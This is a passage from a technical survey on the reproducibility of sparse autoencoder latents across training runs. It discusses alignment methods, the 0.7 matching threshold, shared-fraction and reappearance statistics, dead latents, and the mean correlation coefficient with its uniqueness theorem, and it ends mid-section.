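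Memory is a smaller obstacle than it looks. Stored in full at four bytes per activation, the code of a 24,576-latent SAE over a million tokens takes up 98 GB. But nobody has to store it, because one can calculate the correlation from running totals:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{N \sum_t z_i z'_j - \sum_t z_i \sum_t z'_j}{\sqrt{N\sum_t z_i^2 - \left(\sum_t z_i\right)^2}\;\sqrt{N\sum_t z_j'^2 - \left(\sum_t z'_j\right)^2}}$$

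Here $N$ is the number of tokens. Only $\sum_t z_i z'_j$ requires a separate total for every pair of latents, and for two such SAEs these totals take 2.4 GB. If 32 latents in each SAE are active on a token, that token adds to only 1,024 of the 604 million totals. Wang and colleagues' search across all layers involved 174 billion pairs of latents, whose correlations would fill about 700 GB. Processing one pair of layers at a time and keeping only each latent's best match avoids storing all of these correlations.

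### Aligning the same dictionaries twice

*Beyond SAEs* tests whether it matters if dictionaries are aligned by weights or by activations. It trains dictionaries on CLIP, a model that relates images to text, using seven methods with three seeds each. Each dictionary has 12,288 latents, with about 128 active on each token. For every pair of seeds, the paper runs the one-to-one assignment twice, first on absolute decoder cosines and then on the cosines of footprints over 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Under each assignment, it averages the decoder cosine, the footprint cosine and the token-by-token Pearson correlation of the codes.

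In the table, "by D" means latents were aligned by decoder cosine, and "by F" means they were aligned by footprint. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries, in which the first latents must also reconstruct the input on their own. iSAE is a variant of TopK designed to be more reproducible.

| Method | Decoder cosine, by D | Footprint cosine, by D | Code correlation, by D | Decoder cosine, by F | Footprint cosine, by F | Code correlation, by F |
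|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConSDL | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.744 | 0.769 | 0.844 | 0.745 |
| MP-SAE | 0.694 | 0.653 | 0.276 | 0.644 | 0.672 | 0.288 |
| iSAE | 0.683 | 0.624 | 0.588 | 0.658 | 0.634 | 0.588 |
| TopK | 0.558 | 0.696 | 0.499 | 0.525 | 0.715 | 0.498 |
| ReLU | 0.525 | 0.595 | 0.417 | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.416 |
| BatchTopK | 0.480 | 0.524 | 0.437 | 0.428 | 0.575 | 0.458 |
| Matryoshka | 0.271 | 0.243 | 0.184 | 0.189 | 0.290 | 0.199 |

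The paper describes the ranking of methods as identical under both alignments. The rankings are identical for footprint cosine and code correlation, but for decoder cosine they differ only in that MP-SAE and iSAE swap second and third place.

Aligning by footprint changes the absolute scores, lowering the average decoder cosine by 0.011 to 0.082 and raising the average footprint cosine by 0.006 to 0.051. Both changes are in the expected direction, because each assignment maximises the total of its own measure. The code correlation is a fairer test because neither assignment maximises it, and it changes by at most 0.021.

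The choice of alignment matters most for the dictionaries that are least consistent across runs. Matryoshka's decoder cosine falls by 30% under footprint alignment, so many of its latents must have been matched to different partners. ConSDL's falls by about 1%. Either alignment will match a latent to its counterpart if there is one clear candidate. Otherwise, the match is more or less arbitrary and depends on the measure.

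The choice of what to score matters much more than the choice of how to align. MP-SAE ranks second or third by decoder cosine but sixth of seven by code correlation, and TopK ranks fourth by decoder cosine but second by footprint. MP-SAE's matched latents seem to favour the same images but fire on different patches within them, or at different strengths.

Some of the disagreement between codes may come from imprecise encoders. On artificial data with 3,072 known directions, a ReLU SAE in *Beyond SAEs* recovered the directions with an average cosine of 0.983, but its codes had an average correlation of only 0.833 with the true ones. Keeping the decoder fixed and computing the codes by optimisation raised the correlation to 0.975, though this hardly helped where the learned directions were poor. Two SAEs could therefore have nearly the same dictionary but latents that fire on different inputs.

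*Beyond SAEs* uses decoder alignment by default because it needs no forward passes. Its results support that choice for SAEs trained on the same activations, although they cover only one model and one dictionary size. The results also suggest reporting a code-based score for the aligned pairs, which takes far less computation than correlating all pairs.

### Comparing contexts instead of tokens

All four measures depend on latents firing on the same tokens or images. If one latent fires on "dog" in one sentence and another fires on "dog" in a different sentence, they have no overlap. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) avoids this by comparing the activation vectors on which the latents fire. It uses optimal transport to measure the distance between two latents, whereas Suvorikova and colleagues use it to distribute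 weight among latents.

They take the tokens on which each latent fires most strongly and give each token a weight in proportion to the activation, so that a latent's weights add up to 1. If the weights are $a_p$ for one latent and $b_q$ for the other, the distance is the lowest total cost of turning one set of weighted points into the other:

$$\min_{P \ge 0} \sum_{p,q} P_{pq}\, c(x_p, x_q), \qquad \sum_q P_{pq} = a_p, \quad \sum_p P_{pq} = b_q$$

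The cost $c(x_p, x_q)$ is small when the model represents the two tokens similarly. So the two "dog" latents would be close together if the model represents the word similarly in both sentences.

Cao and colleagues built the method to match latents across layers, where activation vectors follow different distributions. They put both latents in a common space by looking up the activation vectors of one layer at the tokens on which each latent fires. A language model then judged whether 100 randomly chosen matches had similar meanings:

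| Layers matched | Optimal transport | Decoder cosine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68% | 66% |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 13 | 59% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 25 | 34% | 10% |

The advantage over decoder cosine is large on Gemma and slight on GPT-2. This is probably because the GPT-2 SAEs are trained on the residual stream, which successive layers share, while the Gemma SAEs are trained on the separate outputs of each layer's MLP. Decoder cosine does nearly as well when the SAEs share coordinates, so these results don't imply a large gain for SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds.

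One experiment stayed within a single layer of Gemma. It used latents that respond to sums of two digits, some of which fire only when a particular digit appears. Volunteers who didn't know which method had produced each match ranked optimal transport well above decoder cosine. Decoder cosine's matches tended to be latents that were also about arithmetic but responded to different numbers.

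## The matching threshold and the fraction of latents called shared

Every combination of similarity measure and pairing rule gives each latent one similarity score with its partner. To report the percentage of latents that two SAEs share, a researcher has to decide how similar a pair must be to count as a match. The usual threshold is 0.7. The percentage also depends on which latents the researcher includes in the total.

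### The shared fraction as a curve

For a dictionary of $m$ latents with a pairing $\pi$, the shared fraction at threshold $\tau$ is

$$S(\tau) = \frac{\#\{\, i : s(i, \pi(i)) \ge \tau \,\}}{m}.$$

This can only fall as $\tau$ rises. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.75 lowers it by the proportion of latents whose similarity lies between those two values, so the exact threshold matters most when many pairs fall close to it. Here are two invented comparisons with ten latents each:

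| Similarities | S(0.5) | S(0.6) | S(0.7) | S(0.8) | S(0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters: 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.35, 0.32, 0.30, 0.28, 0.25 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One broad cluster: 0.95, 0.88, 0.82, 0.76, 0.72, 0.66, 0.61, 0.55, 0.48, 0.40 | 80% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |

Both comparisons give 50% at the usual threshold. With two clusters, 50% is the share of latents in the upper one, and any threshold in the gap gives the same result. With one broad cluster, no gap separates matches from non-matches, and moving the threshold by 0.1 changes the result by 20 percentage points. Reporting the shares at thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, as *PhysSAE* does, would be enough to tell these two cases apart.

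Real SAEs fall in between. Paulo and Belrose found two clusters of matched pairs on Pythia-160M, which they use to justify counting shared latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-2 SAEs of different sizes and found a cluster of latents with high cosines and a long tail with lower ones. A threshold placed in a long tail always has some latents just above and just below it.

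### Where 0.7 came from

EleutherAI chose a threshold of 0.7 because it excluded over 99% of the latents on which the encoder and decoder assignments disagreed. When the two assignments match a latent to different partners, at least one of the matches is wrong, and the latent may have no correct partner. A threshold that removes nearly all such cases should also remove most other unreliable matches.

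This criterion limits false matches but not the number of good matches the threshold discards. Latents with the same partner in both assignments have an average similarity of 0.72, while the rest average 0.33. The threshold of 0.7 is close to the first average and well above the midpoint between the two. Since some pairs have similarities as high as 0.97, many latents with the same partner in both assignments must fall below 0.7 and count as unshared.

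Leask and colleagues also arrived at 0.7, using a different method. They added latents one at a time from a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents to an SAE with 768, and measured the change in reconstruction error. Latents whose highest decoder cosine similarity with the smaller SAE's latents was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error. More similar latents tended to increase it, because the combined SAE then represented the same thing twice.

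A simple calculation shows why the change might come near 0.7. Suppose the added latent contributes $z\,d$, and the closest direction in the smaller SAE is $d'$, with cosine $c$. Using $d'$ alone, the smaller SAE does best with the contribution $c z\,d'$. Adding $z\,d$ on top of that overshoots by $c z\,d'$. The squared errors before and after are

$$\|z\,d - c z\,d'\|^2 = z^2 (1 - c^2), \qquad \|c z\,d'\|^2 = z^2 c^2.$$

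The addition helps only if $c^2 < 1 - c^2$, which means that $c$ must be below $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$.

The calculation assumes that only one latent of the smaller SAE contributes to reconstructing $z\,d$. If several latents together already reproduce most of $z\,d$, adding $z\,d$ can increase the error even when none of them is very similar to $d$. This may partly explain why Leask and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 for the Gemma Scope SAEs, a public collection trained on Gemma 2. They based both thresholds on exploratory analysis.

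Most later studies took the 0.7 threshold from earlier ones. Gerasimov and colleagues took it from Leask and colleagues, Lim and colleagues took it from Gerasimov and colleagues, and Jedryszek and Crook followed Paulo and Belrose. A common threshold makes results easier to compare, but the agreement isn't independent evidence that 0.7 suits every SAE. Leask and colleagues used 0.4 for Gemma, which is a reason to doubt that 0.7 works for all of them.

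### The published counts

Here are Paulo and Belrose's best-known results, which use the conjunctive rule, and the figures in EleutherAI's earlier blog post:

| SAEs compared | Rule | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32,768 latents (paper) | Same partner, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Pythia-160M, 32,768 latents (blog post) | Both cosines above 0.7 | 53% |
| Pythia-160M, 131,000 latents (blog post) | Same partner, any cosine | Under 70% |
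| Llama 3 8B, 131,000 latents (paper) | Same partner, both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% |

The 42% and the 53% describe SAEs of the same size, trained on the same layer with the same amount of text. The January 2025 preprint already gives 42%. The paper says that both assignments must choose the same partner, whereas the blog post says only that both cosines between matched latents must exceed 0.7. This difference in wording can't account for the gap of 11 percentage points, because fewer than 1% of latents whose two assignments disagree pass the threshold. Neither source explains the change.

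The figure for "same partner, any cosine" isn't comparable with the others, because that rule counts a pair however dissimilar its two latents are.

Paulo and Belrose varied one setting at a time on Pythia-160M and found that the shared fraction fell as they increased the number of latents or the number active at once. The Llama SAEs had four times as many latents as the main Pythia pair, so their lower shared fraction isn't necessarily due to the language model.

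Longer training raised the shared fraction. Li found the same in the study of attribution graphs, using a stricter threshold of 0.9. For SAEs with 16,384 latents, the overlap between seeds had risen to 19.8% after 200 million training activations. In a smaller configuration with 2,048 latents, it was 30.7% after 101 million. Li concluded that a match rate depends on the training budget as well as the model.

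Li also trained both configurations on just 12,288 distinct activations, repeated many times. The overlap was then 0.3% for the smaller SAEs and 0.004% for the larger ones, which is less than one latent per dictionary on average.

### Latents that appear in only one of nine runs

A latent with no match in a second run might have one in a third. EleutherAI first checked this with three SAEs. In the first SAE, 47% of latents had no counterpart in the second, and 35% had none in either of the other two.

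For the paper, Paulo and Belrose extended the test to nine SAEs and matched all 36 pairs. For every combination of two to nine SAEs, they used each SAE in turn as the base and counted the base latents that failed the conjunctive rule against all the others. With all nine SAEs, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one. The blog post gives the same figure for three SAEs, but this is a coincidence because the two analyses start from different shares.

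The 35% is far more than one would expect if all latents were equally likely to reappear. If every latent had a 42% chance of finding a counterpart in each new run, independently of the others, the proportion with none in eight runs would be

$$(1 - 0.42)^8 \approx 0.013,$$

or about 1%. The latents must therefore differ greatly from one another. If 42% is typical of all the pairs, the 65% of latents that do find a counterpart somewhere must find one in about 65% of the other runs on average.

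Paulo and Belrose also fitted a curve to the proportion of latents found in only one SAE as the number of SAEs grew. A power law that levels off above zero fitted significantly better than one that falls to zero, so they concluded that some latents would never have a counterpart, however many SAEs were trained. The curve has only eight points, all calculated from the same nine SAEs, so it is uncertain whether the trend would continue with more SAEs.

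### Reappearance probability

Gerasimov and colleagues measured these differences between latents directly. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, with 64 latents active at a time and the same training data in the same order. They took one SAE as the anchor and looked for each of its latents in the other $N = 95$. The estimated reappearance probability of latent $i$ is the fraction of runs that contain a close enough decoder direction:

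$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{ \max_j \cos\big(d_i, d^{(k)}_j\big) \ge 0.7 \Big\}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $d^{(k)}_j$ is a decoder direction in run $k$. Averaging $\hat{p}_i$ over all latents gives the mean nearest-neighbour shared fraction across the 95 comparisons, which was about 0.75. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but this measure doesn't use the encoder, and the figure comes from a different model and a different kind of layer output.

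Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. With 95 comparisons, a stable latent has a match in at least 91 runs and an unstable one in at most 4. They found that 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The average reappearance probability across all latents was 0.75, so the remaining 38% must have averaged about 0.6.

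The number of runs affects what "stable" means. Lim and colleagues used the same threshold and pairing rule but only three seeds, and called a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs. A latent with an 80% chance of reappearing in another run would pass that test 64% of the time, but it would almost never reach 91 matches out of 95. Lim and colleagues' 57% for GPT-2 therefore isn't directly comparable with Gerasimov and colleagues' 52%. The two studies also differ in layer, dictionary size and amount of training.

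An intermediate reappearance probability can also describe two very different situations. Consider two latents from one SAE and their highest cosines in four other runs:

| Latent | Highest cosine in each run | Estimate at 0.6 | Estimate at 0.7 | Estimate at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98, 0.97, 0.30, 0.28 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.73, 0.71, 0.69, 0.68 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Latent A has an almost perfect match in two runs and nothing close in the others. Latent B has a mediocre match in every run, and small differences put it above or below the threshold of 0.7. Both have an estimate of 0.5 at that threshold, but their estimates differ at the other thresholds.

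### SAE types and the threshold sweep

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the measurement for other types of SAE on the same layer. JumpReLU SAEs give each latent its own learned activation threshold, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity. The table shows the versions with about 60 active latents per token.

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | In between | Unstable |
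|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 18.7% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 25.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 34.6% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 38.0% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 38.0% | 9.8% |

The more stable SAE types here reconstruct the activations less accurately, but this doesn't fully explain the stability of ReLU SAEs. A ReLU SAE with 91 active latents and a TopK SAE with 32 had nearly the same explained variance (0.856 and 0.862), but 76% of the ReLU SAE's latents were stable, compared with 62% of the TopK SAE's. For TopK SAEs, raising the number of active latents from 32 to 80 lowered the stable fraction from 62% to 50% and raised the unstable fraction from 5% to 12%.

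Gerasimov and colleagues recalculated the stable and unstable fractions at a range of cosine thresholds to see how much their results depended on the threshold. As the threshold increased, the stable fraction fell and the unstable fraction rose for every SAE type. ReLU was the most stable at every threshold, followed by JumpReLU, then TopK and BatchTopK, which were nearly identical.

The sweep is good evidence that ReLU SAEs on this layer are more reproducible than TopK SAEs, but it doesn't support any particular figure for how reproducible either type is. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the sizes and membership of the stable and unstable groups depend on both the cosine threshold and the 0.05 and 0.95 cut-offs. In other comparisons, the ranking of SAEs may also change with the threshold. If most of one SAE's matches are excellent and most of another's are mediocre, the second can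 have a higher fraction of shared latents at 0.6 and a lower one at 0.9.

The fractions also vary a lot between models. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on three layers each of GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 to 65,536 latents. The stable fraction ranged from 32% to 68%, and the unstable fraction from 0.5% to 47%. The unstable fraction didn't consistently rise with dictionary size. On layer 4 of GPT-2, it fell from 22% to 9% as the dictionary quadrupled, while on layer 7 of Pythia-160M it rose from 6% to 47%. For layer 7 of GPT-2 with 16,384 latents, this survey found 45% stable and 8% unstable, while the comparison of SAE types found 52% and 10% in what appears to be the same setting.

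The unstable fraction in the main GPT-2 setting fell early in training, then levelled off, and was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### Two rules applied to the same SAEs

The 48% and 1.7% that Jedryszek and Crook reported for their handwritten-digit SAEs come from a lenient rule (highest decoder cosine above 0.7) and a strict one (the conjunctive rule). They also trained versions with a penalty on the SAE's weights, either on their absolute values (L1) or on their squares (L2):

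| Weight penalty | Lenient rule | Strict rule, all latents | Strict rule, live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| L1 | 51.6% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| L2 | 42.9% | 12.5% | 22.5% |

SAEs with the L2 penalty are slightly less consistent than those without it under the lenient rule, but seven times as consistent under the strict rule. Decoder directions are no more likely to reappear with the penalty, but the latents that do reappear are much more likely to have a similar encoder direction as well.

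The ratio of the lenient (decoder-only) figure to the strict (conjunctive) one also varies, from 28 without a penalty to about 3 with the L2 penalty. On TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, the L2 penalty raised the lenient fraction from under 10% to about 50% and the strict fraction of live latents from under 2% to about 35%. A decoder-only figure from one study therefore cannot be converted into a conjunctive figure to compare with another study's.

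### Which latents belong in the total

In the digit experiment, the L2 penalty gives 12.5% or 22.5% under the same strict rule, depending on whether the total includes dead latents. In a TopK SAE, a latent that is never among the $k$ largest gets no training signal from the reconstruction error, so its decoder direction stays close to its random starting value. That value differs between seeds, and the latent has no reason to match anything. (If the runs had shared their starting weights, such latents would match almost perfectly and would raise the shared fraction instead.) If a fraction $\ell$ of latents is live and no dead latent has a match, the two versions of the shared fraction are related by

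$$S_{\text{all}} = \ell \, S_{\text{live}}.$$

Lim and colleagues' SAEs on Pythia-70m provide an extreme case. They counted a latent as live if it fired at least 100 times in 1.31 million held-out tokens. The last column of the table assumes that every stable latent is live:

| Active latents per token | Never fire | Live | Stable, share of all latents | Stable, share of live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
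| 64 | 0.2% | 97.3% | 64.2% | 66% |
| 128 | 1.4% | 89.4% | 55.7% | 62% |
| 256 | 69.3% | 21.4% | 3.4% | 16% |

The choice of total makes little difference at 64 and 128 active latents, but changes the stable fraction nearly fivefold at 256. Dead latents explain only part of the drop at 256, because 16% is still far below the fractions at 64 and 128.

Lim and colleagues considered whether a threshold of 0.7 was too strict for the SAEs with 256 active latents. They set a new threshold for each sparsity level, based on how similar a latent is to random others, and the match rate at 256 rose from 1.0–4.4% to 12.6–15%. The rate at 64 and 128 was 66–84%. Consistency at 256 therefore remains low when either the total or the threshold is changed.

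Excluding dead latents can also make an improvement look larger than it is. With the L2 penalty, only 1,699 of the 16,384 latents in one of Jedryszek and Crook's Pythia SAEs were live. If 35% of those passed the strict rule, about 600 latents were shared. Without the penalty, all 16,384 were live and under 2% passed, or fewer than 330. The percentage rose more than tenfold, but the number of shared latents may have only doubled. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the penalty reducing the dictionary to a suitable size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents might learn similar features.

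There is no standard definition of a live latent. Jedryszek and Crook call a latent live if the cosine between its encoder and decoder directions exceeds 0.1, a test that uses only the weights rather than firing counts. Li's attribution-graph study includes in its total every latent that the SAE selected at least once during training. Lim and colleagues require at least 100 firings, which is much stricter because it excludes any latent that fires less than about once in 13,000 tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues added a second training objective that gives a signal to latents that have not fired for more than 20 batches, so fewer should stay dead.

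A stricter floor on firing frequency will usually raise the shared fraction, because rare latents tend to be the least reproducible. In Paulo and Belrose's nine SAEs, the latents that fired most often had a counterpart in every other run, and those that fired least often had none. However, many latents without a counterpart fired more often than some found in all nine.

Suvorikova and colleagues weight latents by their share of the SAE's total squared activation, which avoids having to choose a floor. They tested SAEs with 3,072 and 6,144 latents on three language models and ranked the latents by this share. The strongest latents, which together made up half of the total squared activation, accounted for only 16% to 29% of the measured disagreement between seeds, while the weakest, which made up the last tenth, accounted for 28% to 40%.

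Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs show a similar imbalance in firing frequency. Stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Multiplying these rates by the number of latents in each group implies that about 38 of the 64 latents active on a typical token are stable. Only about 3, or less than 5%, are unstable, although unstable latents make up 10% of the dictionary.

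## Averages over matched pairs: the mean correlation coefficient

Averaging the similarities of matched pairs doesn't require a threshold. The best-known such average is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed et al., 2026; preprint 2025) proposes it as a routine measure of agreement between training runs.

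### From signals to directions

The MCC comes from independent component analysis. To test a method for separating signals, researchers mix known signals, such as individual voices, and correlate every recovered signal with every original one. They take absolute values, find the best one-to-one pairing and average the paired correlations.

Song and colleagues apply the same steps to decoder directions, where the "correlation" is an absolute cosine:

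$$\mathrm{MCC}(D, D') = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \frac{|d_i \cdot d'_j|}{\|d_i\|\,\|d'_j\|}$$

Here $n$ is the number of latents in the smaller dictionary, $M$ is a one-to-one pairing of $n$ latents from each dictionary, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the best $M$. The two SAEs in the earlier example of one-to-one assignment, which have three latents each, have an MCC of 0.69.

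The pairwise version, PW-MCC, compares two learned dictionaries. With more than two runs, Song and colleagues average it over all pairs of runs. The ground-truth version, GT-MCC, compares a learned dictionary with the true one, so it requires artificial data. If the SAE has more latents than there are true directions, the surplus latents don't count toward GT-MCC.

Papers use the abbreviation MCC in different ways. *Beyond SAEs* uses it for the average correlation between the codes of matched latents. This is closer to the original use, because a latent's code corresponds to a recovered signal.

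### The case for reporting consistency

Song and colleagues want consistency to be "a first-class evaluation axis" for SAEs, reported next to reconstruction error and sparsity. They argue in part that those two metrics aren't enough to decide how sparse an SAE should be. Reconstruction error keeps falling as the number of active latents $k$ rises, so it can't show that $k$ is too large. PW-MCC should fall if $k$ is too small, because the SAE can't represent everything in the input, and also if $k$ is too large, because several sets of latents will do equally well and different runs will learn different ones.

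They also argue that even if an SAE is just a useful decomposition and needn't be unique, it is more valuable when its parts are stable, and that claims about causes or safety depend on that stability. They recommend two or three runs for anyone developing SAE methods or publishing an SAE for others to use. They make an exception for one-off applied projects, where the computation may be better used for longer training or a wider search over settings.

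### When two sparse dictionaries must agree

An MCC of 1 between dictionaries of equal size means they are the same up to the order and scale of their latents. It isn't obvious why two runs would ever reach this score, since a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can decompose an input in many ways. Sparsity can remove this ambiguity. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves conditions under which it does.

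Their theorem uses the spark condition. Call a code $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of its entries are non-zero. A dictionary $D$ satisfies the spark condition if no two $k$-sparse codes give the same vector:

$$D z = D z' \;\Rightarrow\; z = z' \qquad \text{for all } k\text{-sparse } z, z'$$

This condition holds exactly when any $2k$ of its directions are linearly independent. The toy SAE with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ satisfies the condition for $k = 1$, because no two of the directions are parallel. It fails for $k = 2$, because $(3, 4)$ is both 5 times the third direction and 3 times the first plus 4 times the second.

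Suppose a dictionary $D$ satisfies the spark condition and generates every input exactly from a $k$-sparse code, and the inputs are varied enough. Hillar and Sommer prove that any other dictionary of the same size that also reconstructs all these inputs exactly from $k$-sparse codes must equal $D$ up to order and scale. They don't assume that the other dictionary satisfies the spark condition, although Song and colleagues' version of the theorem assumes that both do.

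The proof is easy for $k = 1$, because each input is a multiple of one direction and the other dictionary must contain that direction too. For larger $k$, inputs that use the same $k$ latents lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace. There are finitely many sets of $k$ latents, so with enough inputs, at least $k$ independent ones from that subspace must also share a set in the other dictionary. The two dictionaries therefore generate the same subspaces, and by a lemma the individual directions must also match. With $k = 2$, for example, the plane through $d_1$ and $d_2$ meets the plane through $d_1$ and $d_3$ only along $d_1$.

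The number of inputs needed for the theorem's guarantee can be enormous. With specially constructed codes that work for every such dictionary, the guarantee requires $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ inputs. With random codes, $k + 1$ inputs for each set of $k$ latents are sufficient, for a total of $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$. For 16 latents with 3 active, there are 560 sets, so 2,240 random inputs are enough. For 16,384 latents with 20 active, the same formula gives more than $10^{67}$. Song and colleagues trained SAEs of that size on 500 million tokens. Fewer inputs might still determine the dictionary, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

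To connect the theorem to TopK SAEs, Song and colleagues consider an encoder that recovers every $k$-sparse code from its decoded vector. The spark condition must then hold, because the encoder could not recover two different codes from the same vector. In the preprint, they wrote that TopK training directly optimises for what the theorem requires. In the published version, they more cautiously treat high PW-MCC on real activations as evidence of approximate consistency, not as a guarantee.

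The caution is warranted because the theorem requires exact reconstruction, and the TopK SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 with 64 active latents left about 11% of the variance unexplained. The theorem also doesn't show that training finds a perfect solution, so it can't rule out runs that stop in different local optima.

### Tests with known directions

Song and colleagues' basic test uses 16 random true directions in 8 dimensions. Each of the 50,000 inputs is a sum of 3 directions with normally distributed coefficients, so each possible set of three appears in about 89 inputs. They trained SAEs with 16 latents from five seeds. The TopK SAEs, with $k$ set to the true value of 3, reached a GT-MCC of 0.97, while standard SAEs (ReLU with a penalty on activations) peaked at 0.72 and ended at 0.63. For both types, PW-MCC followed GT-MCC during training and ended near the same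 value.

The TopK SAE's score of 0.97 shows that it can find the true directions under ideal conditions. The comparison with the standard SAE is less informative. By a rough calculation, 16 unrelated random directions in 8 dimensions would score about 0.6, so the standard SAE may have recovered almost none of the true directions.

The standard SAE was also at a disadvantage because about half the coefficients are negative, and a ReLU latent can't fire negatively. It would need two latents for each true direction, one per sign, but it had only one. The TopK encoder in Song and colleagues' proof returns signed activations. If they used the same encoder in the experiment, as the TopK SAE's near-perfect score suggests, then it could represent data that the standard SAE could not.

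They then changed the size of the dictionary, using TopK SAEs with 8 active latents:

| | True directions | Latents | GT-MCC | PW-MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More latents than directions | 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Fewer latents than directions | 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With surplus latents, each run learned several near-copies of the same true direction, which can make PW-MCC low even when both runs recover every direction perfectly. Suppose there are two perpendicular true directions and each SAE has four latents. One run learns three copies of direction 1 and one of direction 2, and the other learns one copy of direction 1 and three of direction 2. Each run has found both directions, so GT-MCC is 1. But only two of the four pairs can match. The other two each pair a copy of direction 1 with a copy of direction 2, at a cosine of 0, so PW-MCC is 0.5.

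With too few latents, both scores fall because the SAE can't represent everything. The 0.75 also makes the SAE look better than it is. In follow-up runs of the same size, the activations had only 20 dimensions, and with 800 true directions in such a small space, any direction is fairly close to one of them.

Song and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong $k$ by training TopK SAEs with $k$ from 2 to 16 on data with 40 true directions in 8 dimensions, 8 of them active at a time. GT-MCC peaked at the correct value of 8. It fell steeply for smaller $k$ and gently for larger $k$, so they advise erring toward a $k$ that is 20 to 50% too large.

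The uniqueness theorem can't explain this result. With 8 active latents, the spark condition requires any 16 directions to be linearly independent, which is impossible in 8 dimensions. Any 8 independent directions can reconstruct any input exactly, so the data don't have a unique sparse decomposition. The peak at $k = 8$ may be real, but it might not occur in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

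### Agreement without recovery

Song and colleagues use PW-MCC as a stand-in for GT-MCC when the true directions are unknown. The best support for this comes from *Beyond SAEs*, which trained seven types of dictionary on 16 kinds of artificial data with 768 dimensions. Across all of these, agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions, and the correlation for codes was 0.99.

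Runs can still agree closely without recovering the true directions. If two concepts, with directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, always occur together and equally strongly, one latent with direction $(0.71, 0.71)$ reconstructs every input, and a penalty on activations favours it over two separate latents. Every run could learn this latent, and the runs would then agree perfectly even though its cosine with either true direction is only 0.71. The theorem doesn't exclude this case because it requires inputs that include each concept without the other.

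*Beyond SAEs* doesn't test for such shared mistakes, because the active directions of each input in its data are chosen independently. Song and colleagues have data that do. They divided 800 true directions into equal clusters and drew the 8 active directions of each input from a single cluster. As the number of clusters rose from 1 to 100, agreement between runs (PW-MCC) rose from 0.62 to 0.67, while GT-MCC stayed near 0.74. With 100 clusters, where runs agreed most, each cluster has exactly eight directions, and all eight are active whenever the cluster occurs. If the coefficients are normally distributed, as in the basic test, the true directions are then impossible to identify, because nothing in the data distinguishes them from mixtures of one another.

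Song and colleagues also warn that high PW-MCC with poor reconstruction may mean $k$ is too small and the runs have found the same incomplete set of features. They treat consistency as a complement to tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

### Results on language models

Song and colleagues trained seven types of SAE on the residual stream of Pythia-160M at layer 8, with 16,384 latents and three seeds. They repeated the experiment on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents and two seeds. The seven types include P-Anneal, a ReLU variant whose penalty gradually changes during training to favour fewer active latents, and Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly.

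| SAE type | PW-MCC, Pythia-160M | PW-MCC, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Anneal | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard | 0.47 | 0.57 |

These are best-case figures, because Song and colleagues tried six sparsity settings for each type and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC. On Pythia, the best TopK SAE used the smallest $k$ they tried (20) and the best standard SAE used the largest penalty, so both might have scored higher with sparser settings.

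Here too, common latents were more consistent than rare ones. In the Pythia TopK SAEs, matched pairs that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51, while the most active pairs averaged 0.96.

To find out whether similar directions have similar meanings, Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write an explanation of each latent from the texts on which it fired most strongly. The model then rated how similar the two explanations in a pair were, on a scale from 1 to 10. They sampled 20 pairs from each range of cosines:

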